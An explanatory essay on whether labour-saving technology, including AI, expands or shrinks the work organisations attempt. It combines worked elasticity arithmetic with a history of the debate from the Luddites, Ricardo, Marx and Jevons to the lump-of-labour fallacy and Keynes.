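# Fixed and growth mindsets about work: whether automation expands or contracts what organisations attempt

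## Two views of how much work there is, and the arithmetic that separates them

Fixed and growth mindsets about work are two assumptions about how much work there is to do. They lead to different expectations when a tool lets people do a job in less time. People have argued over the difference since the factory machines of the early nineteenth century, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. Suppose a firm does ten projects a year and acquires a tool that halves the hours each one needs. It can do the same ten projects and pay for half as many hours, which eventually means employing fewer people. Or it can keep its people and take on more projects, including some it had turned down as too expensive.

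Someone with a fixed mindset about work assumes that an organisation or economy has a set amount of work to do, so faster work needs fewer people. Someone with a growth mindset assumes that worthwhile work remains undone because it costs too much, so faster work lets an organisation attempt more. The terms come from psychology. *Growth Mindset vs. Fixed Mindset*, a guide from the business school IMD, defines a growth mindset as the belief that people can develop their skills and intelligence. Economists call the fixed assumption the lump-of-labour fallacy when someone makes it about a whole economy, but it is sometimes correct about a single firm.

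Executives who sell AI tend to take the growth view. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, says companies have a "backlog of ideas" and expects them to hire more software engineers once AI takes over writing code (Fortune, 2026). Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, makes a similar case about the work companies attempt, though not about hiring, in a passage quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). His examples are contracts that nobody would have reviewed and marketing campaigns that nobody would have launched without AI. Another Fortune article (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that clients already buy most of the legal memos and financial models they want, and that firms will use AI to produce the same ones with fewer people.

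A firm can mix the two responses. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, treats moving work from people to AI as one of several ways a company can gain from the technology, and companies often combine them. A firm can also shrink its workforce without layoffs. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use the AI model Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

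### Four things to count

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose the firm with ten projects starts 15 in the year after it gets the tool. It may finish only 12 of them, because testing and legal approval take as long as before. Slow but necessary stages like these are weak links. Customers may use only ten of the 12, and the firm may also lay off two people. Projects attempted, projects finished, output that customers use and people employed have then changed by different amounts and in different directions.

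Scope expansion is a rise in the number or range of projects attempted. It is the easiest of the four to observe early, and so the easiest to mistake for the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that as AI coding tools spread, new apps increased moderately across four major app marketplaces, but total usage did not increase.

Attempting more work does not always mean employing more people. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, built an economic model that separates projects started, products in operation, hours that employers pay for, and hours that founders work for themselves. A founder can use AI to try out four product ideas in the evenings without employing anyone. Paid hours also differ from headcount, since 10,000 hours a year can mean five people working 2,000 hours each or eight working 1,250. The worked examples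 below are in hours because tools save hours. Whether headcount also changes depends on how the employer divides the hours.

### The project list

In this example, each project takes 1,000 hours and an hour costs $100, so a project costs $100,000. The managers list every project the firm might do, estimate what each would bring in, and carry out those worth more than they cost. Ten qualify, so the firm pays for 10,000 hours.

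The tool cuts a project to 500 hours, or $50,000. The original ten projects still qualify, and so does every project on the list worth between $50,000 and $100,000. If the list has five of those, the firm now carries out 15 projects, so its scope rises by half while its hours fall by a quarter, to 7,500. If the list has 15, the firm carries out 25 projects and needs 12,500 hours. At 20 projects, the total stays at 10,000 hours, because the firm carries out twice as many projects at half the hours each.

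People arguing about automation most often miss the case of the 15-project firm. Its managers were right that there was more worthwhile work to do, and they attempted much more of it, but the firm still needs fewer hours than before. Evidence that organisations attempt more therefore does not by itself show that they employ more people.

Esposito and Zhang state the break-even as an accounting condition that includes hours the simple list leaves out. Paid hours do not fall if and only if the hours for extra output, maintenance of additional products and paid work on unfinished projects together at least equal the direct saving. Here the tool saves 500 hours on each of ten projects, or 5,000 in total. Five extra projects add back 2,500 hours, and 15 add back 7,500. Maintenance makes break-even slightly easier to reach. If every finished project also needs 100 hours of upkeep that the tool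 does not speed up, the firm starts at 11,000 hours, and 19 projects are enough to keep paid hours from falling.

The idea of ranking uses by their value dates back to at least 1844, when the French engineer Jules Dupuit pointed out that cheaper stone would benefit existing buyers and also find new uses, such as paving roads. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, built a model of employment on this observation. In its cloth example, a consumer will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth for draperies only when it is cheap.

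One consequence of the model appears only when the hours are halved more than once. Suppose the firm has fifty possible projects, the best worth $125,000 and each one after it worth $2,500 less than the one before, and that the tool improves several times, each time halving the hours a project takes.

| Hours per project | Cost per project | Projects worth doing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
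| 500 | $50,000 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 250 | $25,000 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 125 | $12,500 | 45 | 5,625 |

The first halving adds 5,000 hours of work, the second removes them, and the third removes nearly half of the remaining hours. The firm attempts more projects at every step, but by the third it is running out of projects worth doing. Bessen proves that many common distributions of value produce this pattern, with buyers responding strongly to price changes when the price is high and weakly when it is low. Someone with a growth mindset can therefore be right about a firm at one date and wrong about it ten years later.

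### The general rule

The amount of labour a business uses equals its output divided by its productivity, where productivity means output per hour. For small changes, it follows that

growth of labour = growth of output − growth of productivity.

How fast output grows depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose that labour is the only cost and that competition forces the firm to pass every saving on to its customers. A one per cent rise in productivity then lowers the price by one per cent, and output grows by the elasticity times one per cent. Substituting gives the rule that Bessen derives:

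growth of labour = (elasticity − 1) × growth of productivity.

A ten per cent rise in productivity increases hours by about five per cent if the elasticity is 1.5, and reduces them by about five per cent if it is 0.5. When the elasticity is above one, saving labour increases total labour used, which is the Jevons paradox applied to people's time. For a large change such as a doubling of productivity, hours are multiplied by two raised to the power (elasticity − 1). The firm that went from ten projects to 15 had an elasticity of about 0.58, and the firm that went to 25 had one of about 1.32.

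The elasticity of demand determines whether automation adds or removes jobs, and faster technical change only makes that effect larger. Bessen notes that where demand is elastic enough, faster technical change means faster job growth.

Few businesses spend money on labour alone, and this makes the condition stricter. Let labour be a share *s* of the cost of a project, with the other inputs (equipment, materials, rent) unchanged for each project. A one per cent rise in productivity now lowers the total cost by only *s* per cent, so output grows by elasticity × *s*, and

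growth of labour = (elasticity × *s* − 1) × growth of productivity.

Hours rise only if elasticity × *s* is greater than one. When labour is half the cost, *s* is 0.5, so the elasticity must exceed two.

If each project on the list also needs $100,000 of equipment, it costs $200,000 before the tool arrives. Halving the hours lowers that to $150,000, a cut of a quarter. The firm still needs 20 projects to keep 10,000 hours of work, so a price cut of a quarter has to double the number of projects. For a change this large, the elasticity has to be about 2.4. It is somewhat above two because the tool reduces labour's share of the cost from a half to a third.

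All of this assumes that people work the hours that remain. Bessen makes the same reservation, since demand for a product no longer affects demand for workers if a machine replaces them completely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which firms can fill positions with AI systems as well as people. At an elasticity of 1.5, which is good for employment under the simple rule, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of four and eight, it rose by 0.7 and 0.3 points. The AI systems ended up with about a third of the work in every case, so firms had to grow a great deal before there was enough work for both.

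### What weakens the response

Cheaper work expands demand only if someone faces a lower price. A firm choosing among its own internal projects gets the whole saving, while a supplier's customers get only what the supplier passes on. In *Automation and Taxation* (2021), how much it passes on depends on competition in the market. If a supplier halves its costs but cuts its price by a quarter, demand will respond only to the price cut, and the supplier will keep the rest of the saving as profit.

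Esposito and Zhang also count the costs of using AI, including the price of computing and the hours people spend reviewing and correcting the output. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI only when the full cost of an acceptable result is lower than the cost of having a person do it. A tool that halves drafting time may save little if it also doubles checking time.

Shortages of things other than labour can also limit how many projects a firm takes on. Suppose that 25 projects would be profitable but the firm has capital and managers for only 18. Those 18 need 9,000 hours, fewer than the firm began with, although all 25 would have needed more. Esposito and Zhang similarly assume that each additional project takes more of founders' time, because good ideas and scarce skills become harder to find as the number of projects grows. Their simulations also show the effect of the time it takes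 to win customers and build distribution. After a sudden improvement in AI, paid hours fell by 4.6 per cent and took about three years to recover when existing products needed time to expand, but fell by only 0.07 per cent when they could expand at once. These figures depend on parameters that Esposito and Zhang chose, but the order of events does not need special assumptions, because a firm can save hours on a working product at once, while a new project has to be built and sold.

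Some work comes in a set quantity. The number of tax returns in a country depends on how many people and companies have to file, not on what accountants charge. An accountant may use the time saved to offer tax planning, for which demand is more open-ended, but that is a different service and some clients will not want it. A grocery business may contain both kinds of work. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) predicts that cheaper autonomous delivery will increase the number of deliveries and the number of workers employed to pick orders, while the total volume of groceries will hardly change because people need only so much food.

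Committed believers in growth accept the point in principle. In *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, George (2026) rejects the idea of a fixed amount of work but concedes in a footnote that a household can use only so many cars. George replies that demand for thinking has no such limit in sight. That may be true of thinking in general, but employers buy specific things such as tax returns, contract reviews and software, each with its own elasticity.

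### Firm, occupation and economy

A firm can grow by taking work from its rivals. Suppose a town has ten tax preparers, each handling 100 returns a year at four hours a return, for a total of 4,000 hours. One of them buys a tool that cuts the time per return to two hours, lowers its price, and attracts 200 returns from the other nine. Its hours rise from 400 to 600, and it hires. The others lose 800 hours. The town still files 1,000 returns, but the total hours fall to 3,400. Because of this effect, which economists call business stealing, a finding that firms with new technology grow faster cannot show that the technology creates work overall.

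The size of an occupation can also change differently from that of the firms that employ it. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports the argument that software engineers have clustered in technology companies because software projects cost too much to justify elsewhere. If projects become cheap, a hospital or a haulage firm may hire its first engineer, and the occupation can grow even if every technology company employs fewer. An occupation can also shrink when a tool moves its tasks to another occupation. The World Economic Forum (2016) gives the example of telephone operators, whose numbers have fallen while those of receptionists have risen. Besides price, it matters how easily the technology can replace the worker. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that an occupation will expand when demand for its services is elastic and technology is a poor substitute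 for its skills.

Across a whole economy, the effect on work depends on where the saved money goes as well as on the hours saved. The firm that keeps its ten projects and saves 5,000 hours also saves $500,000 a year, less the cost of the tool. That money goes to customers as lower prices, to shareholders as profit or to the remaining staff as higher pay, and most of them will spend some of it. If they spent the whole sum on other people's labour at $100 an hour, it would pay for 5,000 hours of work elsewhere. Usually some of it goes on land, machines or imports, or stays in the bank, so the new work can fall short of the hours lost or arrive late.

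The spending also goes to trades other than the one that made the saving. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that households want more health care as they grow richer, but do not buy many more cars or fridges, so jobs can disappear in one sector and appear in another with a net gain. George gives travel agents as an example, drawing on the economist Ernie Tedeschi. Payrolls at American travel agencies are about half what they were in 2000, while the share of the population in work, adjusted for ageing, is about the same. George infers that the agents found other jobs, but the totals cannot establish that, since they would be the same if the agents had retired early and other people had taken the new jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, is more guarded, concluding that automation might force workers to make disruptive moves to new industries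 and learn new skills even if it causes no mass unemployment.

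## The dispute over machinery, from the Luddites to Jevons (1811–1865)

The Luddites were textile workers in the Midlands and north of England who broke machines between 1811 and 1817, supposedly under a commander called Ned Ludd. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) describes skilled workers who objected to how employers used particular machines, a narrower complaint than the general dislike of technology that people now associate with the name.

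In Nottinghamshire, employers used wide knitting frames to make cheap material, which they cut and sewed into stockings instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. They also took on "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship required by law. In Yorkshire, the men who cropped the nap from woollen cloth with heavy hand shears faced competition from a shearing frame that needed much less skill. Around Manchester, factory owners used steam-powered looms to push down weavers' pay.

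The knitters' grievances only partly resemble the belief that there is a fixed amount of work. They wanted their old rates of pay restored, and they feared that shoddy stockings would ruin the trade's reputation. Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, a history of the knitting industry, reports that they first tried to negotiate, and that by 1812 the Luddites had smashed more than 800 frames. The market was also shrinking, so cheaper stockings could do little for employment. Demand for men's hosiery had collapsed during the war with Napoleon, and government decrees barred trade with France and its allies.

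Most of the Luddites' stated demands concerned pay and the quality of the work, which suggests that machinery was not their main grievance. Binfield reaches the same conclusion because the attacks stopped when trade reopened, food prices eased and some employers made concessions, although the machines remained. That is weaker evidence, because the government also used spies and soldiers against the Luddites and executed several of them.

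### The compensation theory

Many economists of the period argued that workers who lost their jobs to machines would find new ones. Karl Marx, in *Capital* (1867), called this the theory of compensation and attributed it to James Mill, John Stuart Mill and several of their contemporaries. David Ricardo, who had held this view and then given it up, wrote one of the clearest summaries of it in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821.

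Ricardo had assumed that competition would force the price of a machine-made article down to its new cost, so that customers ended up with the saving. If machinery let the same workers make four times as many stockings, and people bought only twice as many, half the workers would have to leave the trade (an elasticity of 0.5 if labour is the only cost). But he expected customers to want other things, and quoted Adam Smith's remark that the stomach limits the desire for food, while the desire for buildings, dress and furniture has no certain boundary. This is the growth mindset applied to a whole economy. It depends on prices falling, and on people spending what they save on things that take labour to make.

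Building and maintaining the machines also creates work. For this to make up for the jobs lost, it would have to take as much labour as the machines save, or manufacturers would have to keep buying more machines every year.

Ricardo's original argument relied mostly on capital. He pictured employers paying wages out of a stock of capital that they held at the start of each year. He reasoned that if a manufacturer needed fewer workers, the capital that used to pay them would still exist, and its owner would want to use it to hire people to make something else. Owners could also save their extra profits and use them to hire more people. The argument about existing capital assumes that the capital stays in a form that can pay wages, an assumption Ricardo later rejected.

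### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he wrote in a private letter that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, attribute the change mainly to events. Ricardo had formed his early view when cotton spinning was the obvious example. Machines had cut the time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to about 300, but the cheap yarn created so much work in weaving that displaced spinners could become weavers. Then factories began to adopt power looms, and the weavers had no comparable trade to move into. Ricardo sat on a parliamentary committee on poor relief in these years and would have heard about their distress.

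The evidence about what changed Ricardo's mind is circumstantial. The economist John Barton put the argument against machinery to him in 1817, and Ricardo rejected it, which suggests that something later persuaded him. He mentioned only "further reflection".

His example concerns a capitalist with £20,000 who both farms and manufactures necessities. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools, and £13,000 in a stock of food and necessities that supports the workers for a year. In an ordinary year they produce goods worth £15,000. The capitalist keeps £2,000 as profit, a return of ten per cent on his £20,000, and has £13,000 left to employ the same workers again. Then, for one year, he sets half of them to build a machine.

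| | Ordinary year | Year the machine is built | Each year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

At the end of the building year, the capitalist has buildings and tools worth £7,000, a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £5,500. His capital is still £20,000, and he has had his usual profit. But the stock that can support workers has shrunk by 58 per cent, because half of them spent the year building the machine instead of producing food and necessities. From then on, the smaller workforce needs to produce only £7,500 of goods a year, after repairs to the machine, to replace its own wages and yield the same £2,000 profit.

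Ricardo called the £2,000 the net produce and the whole output the gross produce. He wrote that he had been wrong to suppose the two always rise together. Owners choose machines for the sake of the net produce, but the number of people a country can employ depends on the gross produce. The owner in the example gains no money, but the same £2,000 buys more if the machine makes goods cheaper, and an owner who adopts a machine before competitors do can earn extra profit for a time. Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machinery often harmed them was not based on "prejudice and error".

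Output halves in this example, so the business attempts less and employs fewer people. In another of Ricardo's examples, output rises. A farmer with 100 men finds that the farm would produce more if the food for 50 of them went to horses instead. Those 50 men lose their jobs unless the farmer's income rises enough for him to employ them too.

Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He explained that his example assumed a sudden invention, which the capitalist pays for with stock that would otherwise have paid wages. In practice, inventions arrive gradually, and owners mostly buy machines with new savings. If the capitalist had paid the machine's builders out of three or four years' profits, the £13,000 would have stayed intact. Cheaper goods also make it easier for owners to save, and Ricardo expected those savings to restore the demand for labour before long and then raise it further.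 But he thought demand for labour would still grow more slowly than capital, because a rising share of capital would go into machines. If a country refused machinery, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. The historian Joel Mokyr and his colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson cite, emphasise this longer-run optimism. The two readings are compatible, since Ricardo did not say how long the recovery would take.

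### Marx's reply to the compensation theory

Marx argued that machinery does not automatically free any capital. In his example, a carpet factory spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on 100 workers at £30 each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 on a machine. The business still employs £6,000 of capital, but £1,500 of it has moved from wages to equipment, leaving nothing to hire anyone else. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could have employed about 16 of the 50, and fewer once the owner had bought materials for them.

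Marx argued that building the machine employs fewer people than the machine replaces, because its price covers not only the builders' wages but also materials and their employer's profit. The machine also lasts for years, so the builders stay employed only if other carpet manufacturers keep replacing workers with machines. The 50 workers who lost their jobs stop buying £1,500 of goods, and the people who make those goods may then lose their jobs too.

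The example is stronger over one year than over ten. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs the owner £150 a year and saves £1,500 a year in wages, leaving £1,350 a year that someone can spend on labour elsewhere. Marx accepted something close to this later in the same section. He allowed that machinery could increase employment in other industries, and that the growing wealth of the rich created work in luxury trades and domestic service. But he denied that the displaced workers were rehired with the capital that had previously employed them. He wrote that rehiring them took new capital, and that workers left fit for only one trade by years of narrow work could expect only the worst-paid jobs elsewhere.

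Marx also stated a condition that both sides could accept. If a machine makes only as much of an article as people used to make by hand, total labour must fall, even counting the people who build the machine and mine its coal. Otherwise the article would not be cheaper, at least if pay and profits are similar in the trades involved. Marx agreed that in practice people usually buy far more of the cheaper article. He was less impressed by new industries as a source of work. The 1861 census for England and Wales recorded 94,145 people in gas, telegraphy, photography, steam navigation and railways together, compared with more than 1.2 million domestic servants. Those five industries employed a little over one per cent of the eight million people he counted as economically active.

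### Wages and Engels' pause

Historians agree that handloom weavers lost income. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence (£1) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to the wage series that Acemoglu and Johnson use, while pay in cotton factories stayed at about 120 pence. It is harder to establish what happened to workers in general.

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker in Britain with the real wage, or pay adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In Allen's model, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Owners saved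 and invested part of those profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose with productivity. This resembles the recovery Ricardo expected, except that it took decades.

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) argues that wages lagged behind output per worker, but by less than earlier estimates implied. Crafts kept an earnings series built by Allen but used newer estimates of output. On these figures, output per worker rose by about 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, and real earnings by about 21 per cent.

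Crafts also rejects Allen's conclusion that labour's share of national income fell. Crafts argues that calculating this share requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produced, not of what workers consumed. The two sets of prices moved differently because exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. On this basis, labour's share rose slightly, from 56 per cent in 1800 to 59 per cent in 1840, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 49 per cent. Profits also took a larger share in Crafts's figures, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents.

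Other wage series show more improvement. Crafts reports that Gregory Clark's figures imply a 46.5 per cent rise in real earnings between 1780 and 1840, although both Allen and Crafts think Clark's series is no better than the ones they use. Humphries and Weisdorf argue in *Unreal wages?* (2019) that estimates based on daily wages understate what workers earned in these decades, and their own figures imply a rise of 35 per cent. By contrast, Feinstein allowed for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life in *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

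The wage evidence is thin. *Predictive Modeling the Past* (Paker, Stephenson and Wallis, 2025) points out that the largest collection of English wage records averages 13 observations of labourers' pay a year between 1209 and 1914.

Even an agreed wage series would not isolate the effect of machines, because Britain's population was growing unusually fast. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, attribute the stagnation of wages to this population growth. Crafts estimates that a comparable increase in population in earlier centuries would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so by that standard a small rise was a good result. Slow wage growth across the economy is therefore poor evidence that machinery reduced the demand for labour. Weaving provides much better evidence, because weavers' pay fell as a machine that did their job spread.

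### Jevons on coal and labour

The most influential argument for expansion came from William Stanley Jevons's *The Coal Question* (1865). Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, although many people in the 1860s expected them to make it last longer.

Jevons began by noting that the coal an industry burns equals the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. If blast furnaces come to need less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and attracts new capital, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that total coal use rises, although each furnace burns less. If that does not happen in the iron trade, Jevons added, cheap iron will stimulate other industries that burn coal. The arithmetic is the same as for the firm with a list of projects, with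 furnaces in place of projects and tons of coal in place of hours.

Jevons's history of the steam engine shows why the number of works could grow so much. Thomas Savery's early engine "consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high" for anyone to use it in practice. More efficient engines then made one use after another affordable, beginning with draining mines. In 1769 an average engine could raise 5.6 million pounds of water one foot on a bushel of coal, and by 1830 an average engine in Cornwall could raise 43 million. He thought steam ploughing would be next, once engines became cheaper.

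Jevons's most striking figures come from Scotland, where ironmakers cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third of the earlier amount and total coal consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But an earlier writer whom he quoted attributed the growth of the iron trade only "in some part" to the fuel-saving process.

Jevons made an exception for coal burned in household grates, about a third of the total. He thought that if families heated their homes more efficiently, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground.

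Near the start of this argument, Jevons made the comparison with labour. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work for the moment, but demand for the cheaper products grows so much that employment eventually widens, often increasing demand for the same people whose labour the machine saves. He gave the example of seamstresses, saying that the sewing machine had perhaps harmed none of them and had often raised their wages. Marx, who like Jevons gave no figures, wrote two years later that the number of seamstresses had kept growing until the sewing machine appeared.

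*The Coal Question* is weak support for the claim that saving labour creates jobs, because its evidence is about coal. Jevons treated the effect on labour as an accepted fact and used it to make his claim about coal more believable. An efficient engine still has to burn some coal, whereas a machine may leave its former operators with nothing to do. Jevons also expected a better engine to replace more hand labour while increasing the use of coal.

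## The lump-of-labour fallacy and the campaign for shorter hours (1891–1930s)

Jevons assumed that cheaper goods would bring workers back into employment, but many workers doubted it. Economists still call their supposed mistake the lump-of-labour fallacy, a name that comes from an argument about pay. In 1891 David Schloss, who had investigated the East London boot trade for Charles Booth's survey of working life, published an article on why working men disliked piece-work, in which an employer pays for each item made instead of each hour worked.

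Schloss thought most of the workers' reasons for disliking piece-work were sound. Employers often cut the price per article once people began to earn well, so extra effort brought no lasting gain. Repair jobs varied too much to price fairly in advance. But he rejected one reason, and illustrated it with a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. On piece-work the man made about twice as many as before, and he felt guilty because, he said, "I am taking away the work of another man".

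Schloss called the belief behind this remark "the theory of the Lump of Labour". In the passage Walker quotes in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, the theory is that there is a fixed amount of work, and that each man should avoid doing too much so that the lump can be "spread out thin" over everyone. Schloss saw self-interest in this as well as kindness, because unemployed members drew on union funds and might accept work below the union rate.

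He responded by comparing deliberately slow work to using bad tools. Nobody would try to create jobs by replacing steam ploughs with iron ones, then iron ploughs with wooden ones, and finally scratching the ground with their fingers. Slow work likewise reduces output, he argued, and since wages come out of national income, a country that produces less has less to pay its workers.

The analogy works for a country but not necessarily for the dockyard. Washers are a tiny part of a ship's cost, so cheaper washers would hardly increase the number of ships ordered. The man may well have been right about his colleague's job. Schloss treated tin-plate workers as a separate case. They limited output to keep prices, and therefore wages, from falling, which can make sense where price has little effect on how much people buy.

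The phrase was older than the theory. Schloss had used "the lump of labour" as working-class slang in an earlier article, and EconoSpeak's *as common as ditchwater* (2016) traces similar wording in fiction. Schloss cited real union rules, including one from a labourers' lodge in Bradford warning members that doing double the required work left others unemployed. The blog post therefore goes too far when it calls the theory a caricature that he invented for middle-class readers.

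### From slow work to short hours

Schloss said that the fallacy he described had nothing to do with the length of the working day. He favoured an eight-hour day, provided that people worked well during it. Campaigners in Britain and the United States were then demanding an eight-hour day for several reasons. Webb and Cox (1891), in *The Eight Hours Day*, thought that the movement drew its strength from a "longing for a brighter, fuller life" and that any rise in wages would be incidental. *Economic essays* suggests that union leaders in the United States made shorter hours their central demand because the theory behind it helped them to organise.

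Many campaigners also promised jobs. The economist Charles Beardsley summarised their case in 1895, in an article excerpted by the economics blog Angry Bear. The campaigners argued that shorter hours would have the same effect as withdrawing some workers from the labour market. The unemployed would fill the gap, and wages would rise once they stopped competing for other people's jobs. For example, 100 people working ten hours a day supply 1,000 hours. At eight hours each they supply 800, so the employer needs 25 more people.

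John Rae, who supported the eight-hour day, objected in 1894 that the effect of shorter hours on employment was not "a simple sum in arithmetic". He expected rested workers to produce as much in the shorter day as they had in the longer one, so their employers would not need to hire anyone else. Rae also dismissed a more careful argument by Webb and Cox, saying that the unemployed could not be paid from capital that would exist only after they had started work. Walker points out that this revived the wages-fund doctrine, which, much as Ricardo had, treated the capital available for wages as fixed in the short run. Rae was therefore relying on a fixed amount of pay even as he criticised others for treating the amount of work as fixed.

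Employers' associations and newspapers took up Rae's conclusion in the early 1900s, and the charge Schloss had made against slow work gradually became a standard reply to campaigners for shorter hours. Economics textbooks by Raymond Bye, first published in 1924, and later by Paul Samuelson taught students to refute the fallacy. Writers have since made the same charge against people who fear losing jobs to machines, immigrants or older workers who delay retirement, and it is now common in arguments about AI.

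### The argument and its premises

The reasoning that Schloss attacked has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The economy needs a fixed number of hours of work.
2. A machine, an immigrant or a faster colleague does some of those hours.
3. Everyone else therefore has that many fewer hours to do.

The version about shorter hours starts from the same first premise, that the total number of hours worked is fixed. If it is, cutting everyone's hours by a fifth must raise employment by a quarter.

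Both versions are logically valid, but the first premise is false. Gruber, Milligan and Wise (2010) cite the number of women who took paid work in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a twelve-country study of retirement and youth employment. The American labour force gained almost 48 million women between 1960 and 2007, while the employment rate of men changed little. Men's employment rates fell in nearly all the countries studied, but on average they fell least where women's employment had risen most.

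Machines can reduce employment or earnings even though the amount of work is not fixed. Suppose 1,000 people in a town each work 40 hours a week, and new machines save 4,000 of their 40,000 hours. If cheaper goods then create 3,000 hours of new work, the town is still short 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time jobs. If new work replaced all 4,000 hours but took three years to appear, the town would be short 100 full-time jobs in the meantime. If the new work appeared at once but in jobs that paid half as much, employment would recover but earnings would not. Someone who expects any of these outcomes is not committing the fallacy. Handloom weavers, for example, could see that their own pay was falling without any theory about the total amount of work.

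The rebuttal is stronger when applied to additional workers than to machines. Immigrants, and 62-year-olds who stay in work, spend their wages, which adds to the demand for labour as well as the supply. Machines earn no wages, so any new work depends on how their owners and customers use the savings. A shorter working week adds neither workers nor, by itself, spending, so its effect on jobs depends on how it changes output and the cost of producing it.

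### Walker's critique and the reply

Tom Walker has argued for more than two decades that economists use the charge of fallacy to avoid this question. In *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (2007), he doubts that the charge has an authentic basis and complains that explanations of it contradict one another. His earlier chapter on work-sharing, the policy of cutting hours to spread jobs among more people, gives examples from three economics dictionaries. According to one, believers in the lump forget that the demand for labour depends on wages; according to another, their view leaves little for macroeconomic policy to do; and according to the third, they overlook new wants and industries.

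Labour economists also disagree about why shorter hours fail to create jobs. Jennifer Hunt argued that shorter hours make labour more expensive, so firms use less of it. Richard Layard and his colleagues argued that lower unemployment would push up inflation until the government acted to reduce it, raising unemployment again. Walker says either argument might be right, but neither shows that campaigners believed in a fixed amount of work. Hunt wrote that their reasoning was "usually" based on this belief, but cited no campaigner who held it.

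Walker would prefer economists to return to a theory Sydney Chapman set out in 1909. Chapman argued that tired people work less well, so beyond some point a longer day reduces total output. An employer who shortens the day pays for the change at once, but a rival can then hire away the rested workers by offering slightly more. Workers also tend to overlook the effect of long hours on their future earnings. Competition can therefore lead to a working day that is too long for both employers and workers.

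Walker quantified this using estimates by the economist Edward Denison, who thought that weekly output per person peaked at about 48.6 hours and output per hour at about 33.9. Cutting the week by ten per cent, from 42 hours to 37.8, would then reduce each person's weekly output by 5.6 per cent and raise output per hour by 4.9 per cent. Employers would need 5.9 per cent more full-time workers to produce as much as before.

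That last figure assumes constant output, so it shows how many jobs a shorter week would create only if firms chose to keep producing the same amount. It also depends heavily on pay. Walker allows for a moderate rise in hourly wages to make up part of the lost income. If employers had to keep weekly pay unchanged, hourly pay would rise by 11 per cent, more than twice the gain in productivity, and each unit of output would cost more to make.

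Some people do reason as Schloss described, and Walker concedes in Angry Bear's *Worstall's Malignant Lump* that some of those accused of the fallacy may assume a fixed amount of work. Governments have come close to putting the idea into law. A Portuguese law of 1983, quoted in Lopes and Tondini's *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (2022), restricted overtime because of the need to distribute "existing work" among as many workers as possible. In 1981 the French prime minister Pierre Mauroy, quoted by Gruber and colleagues, asked older workers in Lille to retire at 55 and leave their jobs to their sons and daughters. Britain's Labour Party said in its 1987 manifesto that an early retirement scheme could take as many as 160,000 people out of unemployment.

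These examples justify the charge against particular laws and speeches, but not against everyone who wants a shorter week. Economists have been quick to make it. Tito Boeri and his co-authors, citing Walker, wrote in 2017 that "Economists are active militants against the concept". Angry Bear's *The Nastiest Motives of Nasty People* (2018) quotes the sentence.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. Fearing this kind of unemployment does not require believing that the amount of work is fixed, since the amount could grow every year but too slowly to make up for the labour saved. Keynes thought of this as a temporary problem of adjustment.

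Keynes was optimistic about the longer run. The Daily Economy's *Why Keynes Would Have Feared AI — and Why We Shouldn't* recounts his prediction that rising productivity would allow a 15-hour working week within a hundred years, and that people would then struggle with how to use their freedom from "pressing economic cares". The forecast assumes that most people will eventually have enough. Keynes made an exception for the desire to be better off than others, which he thought might have no limit.

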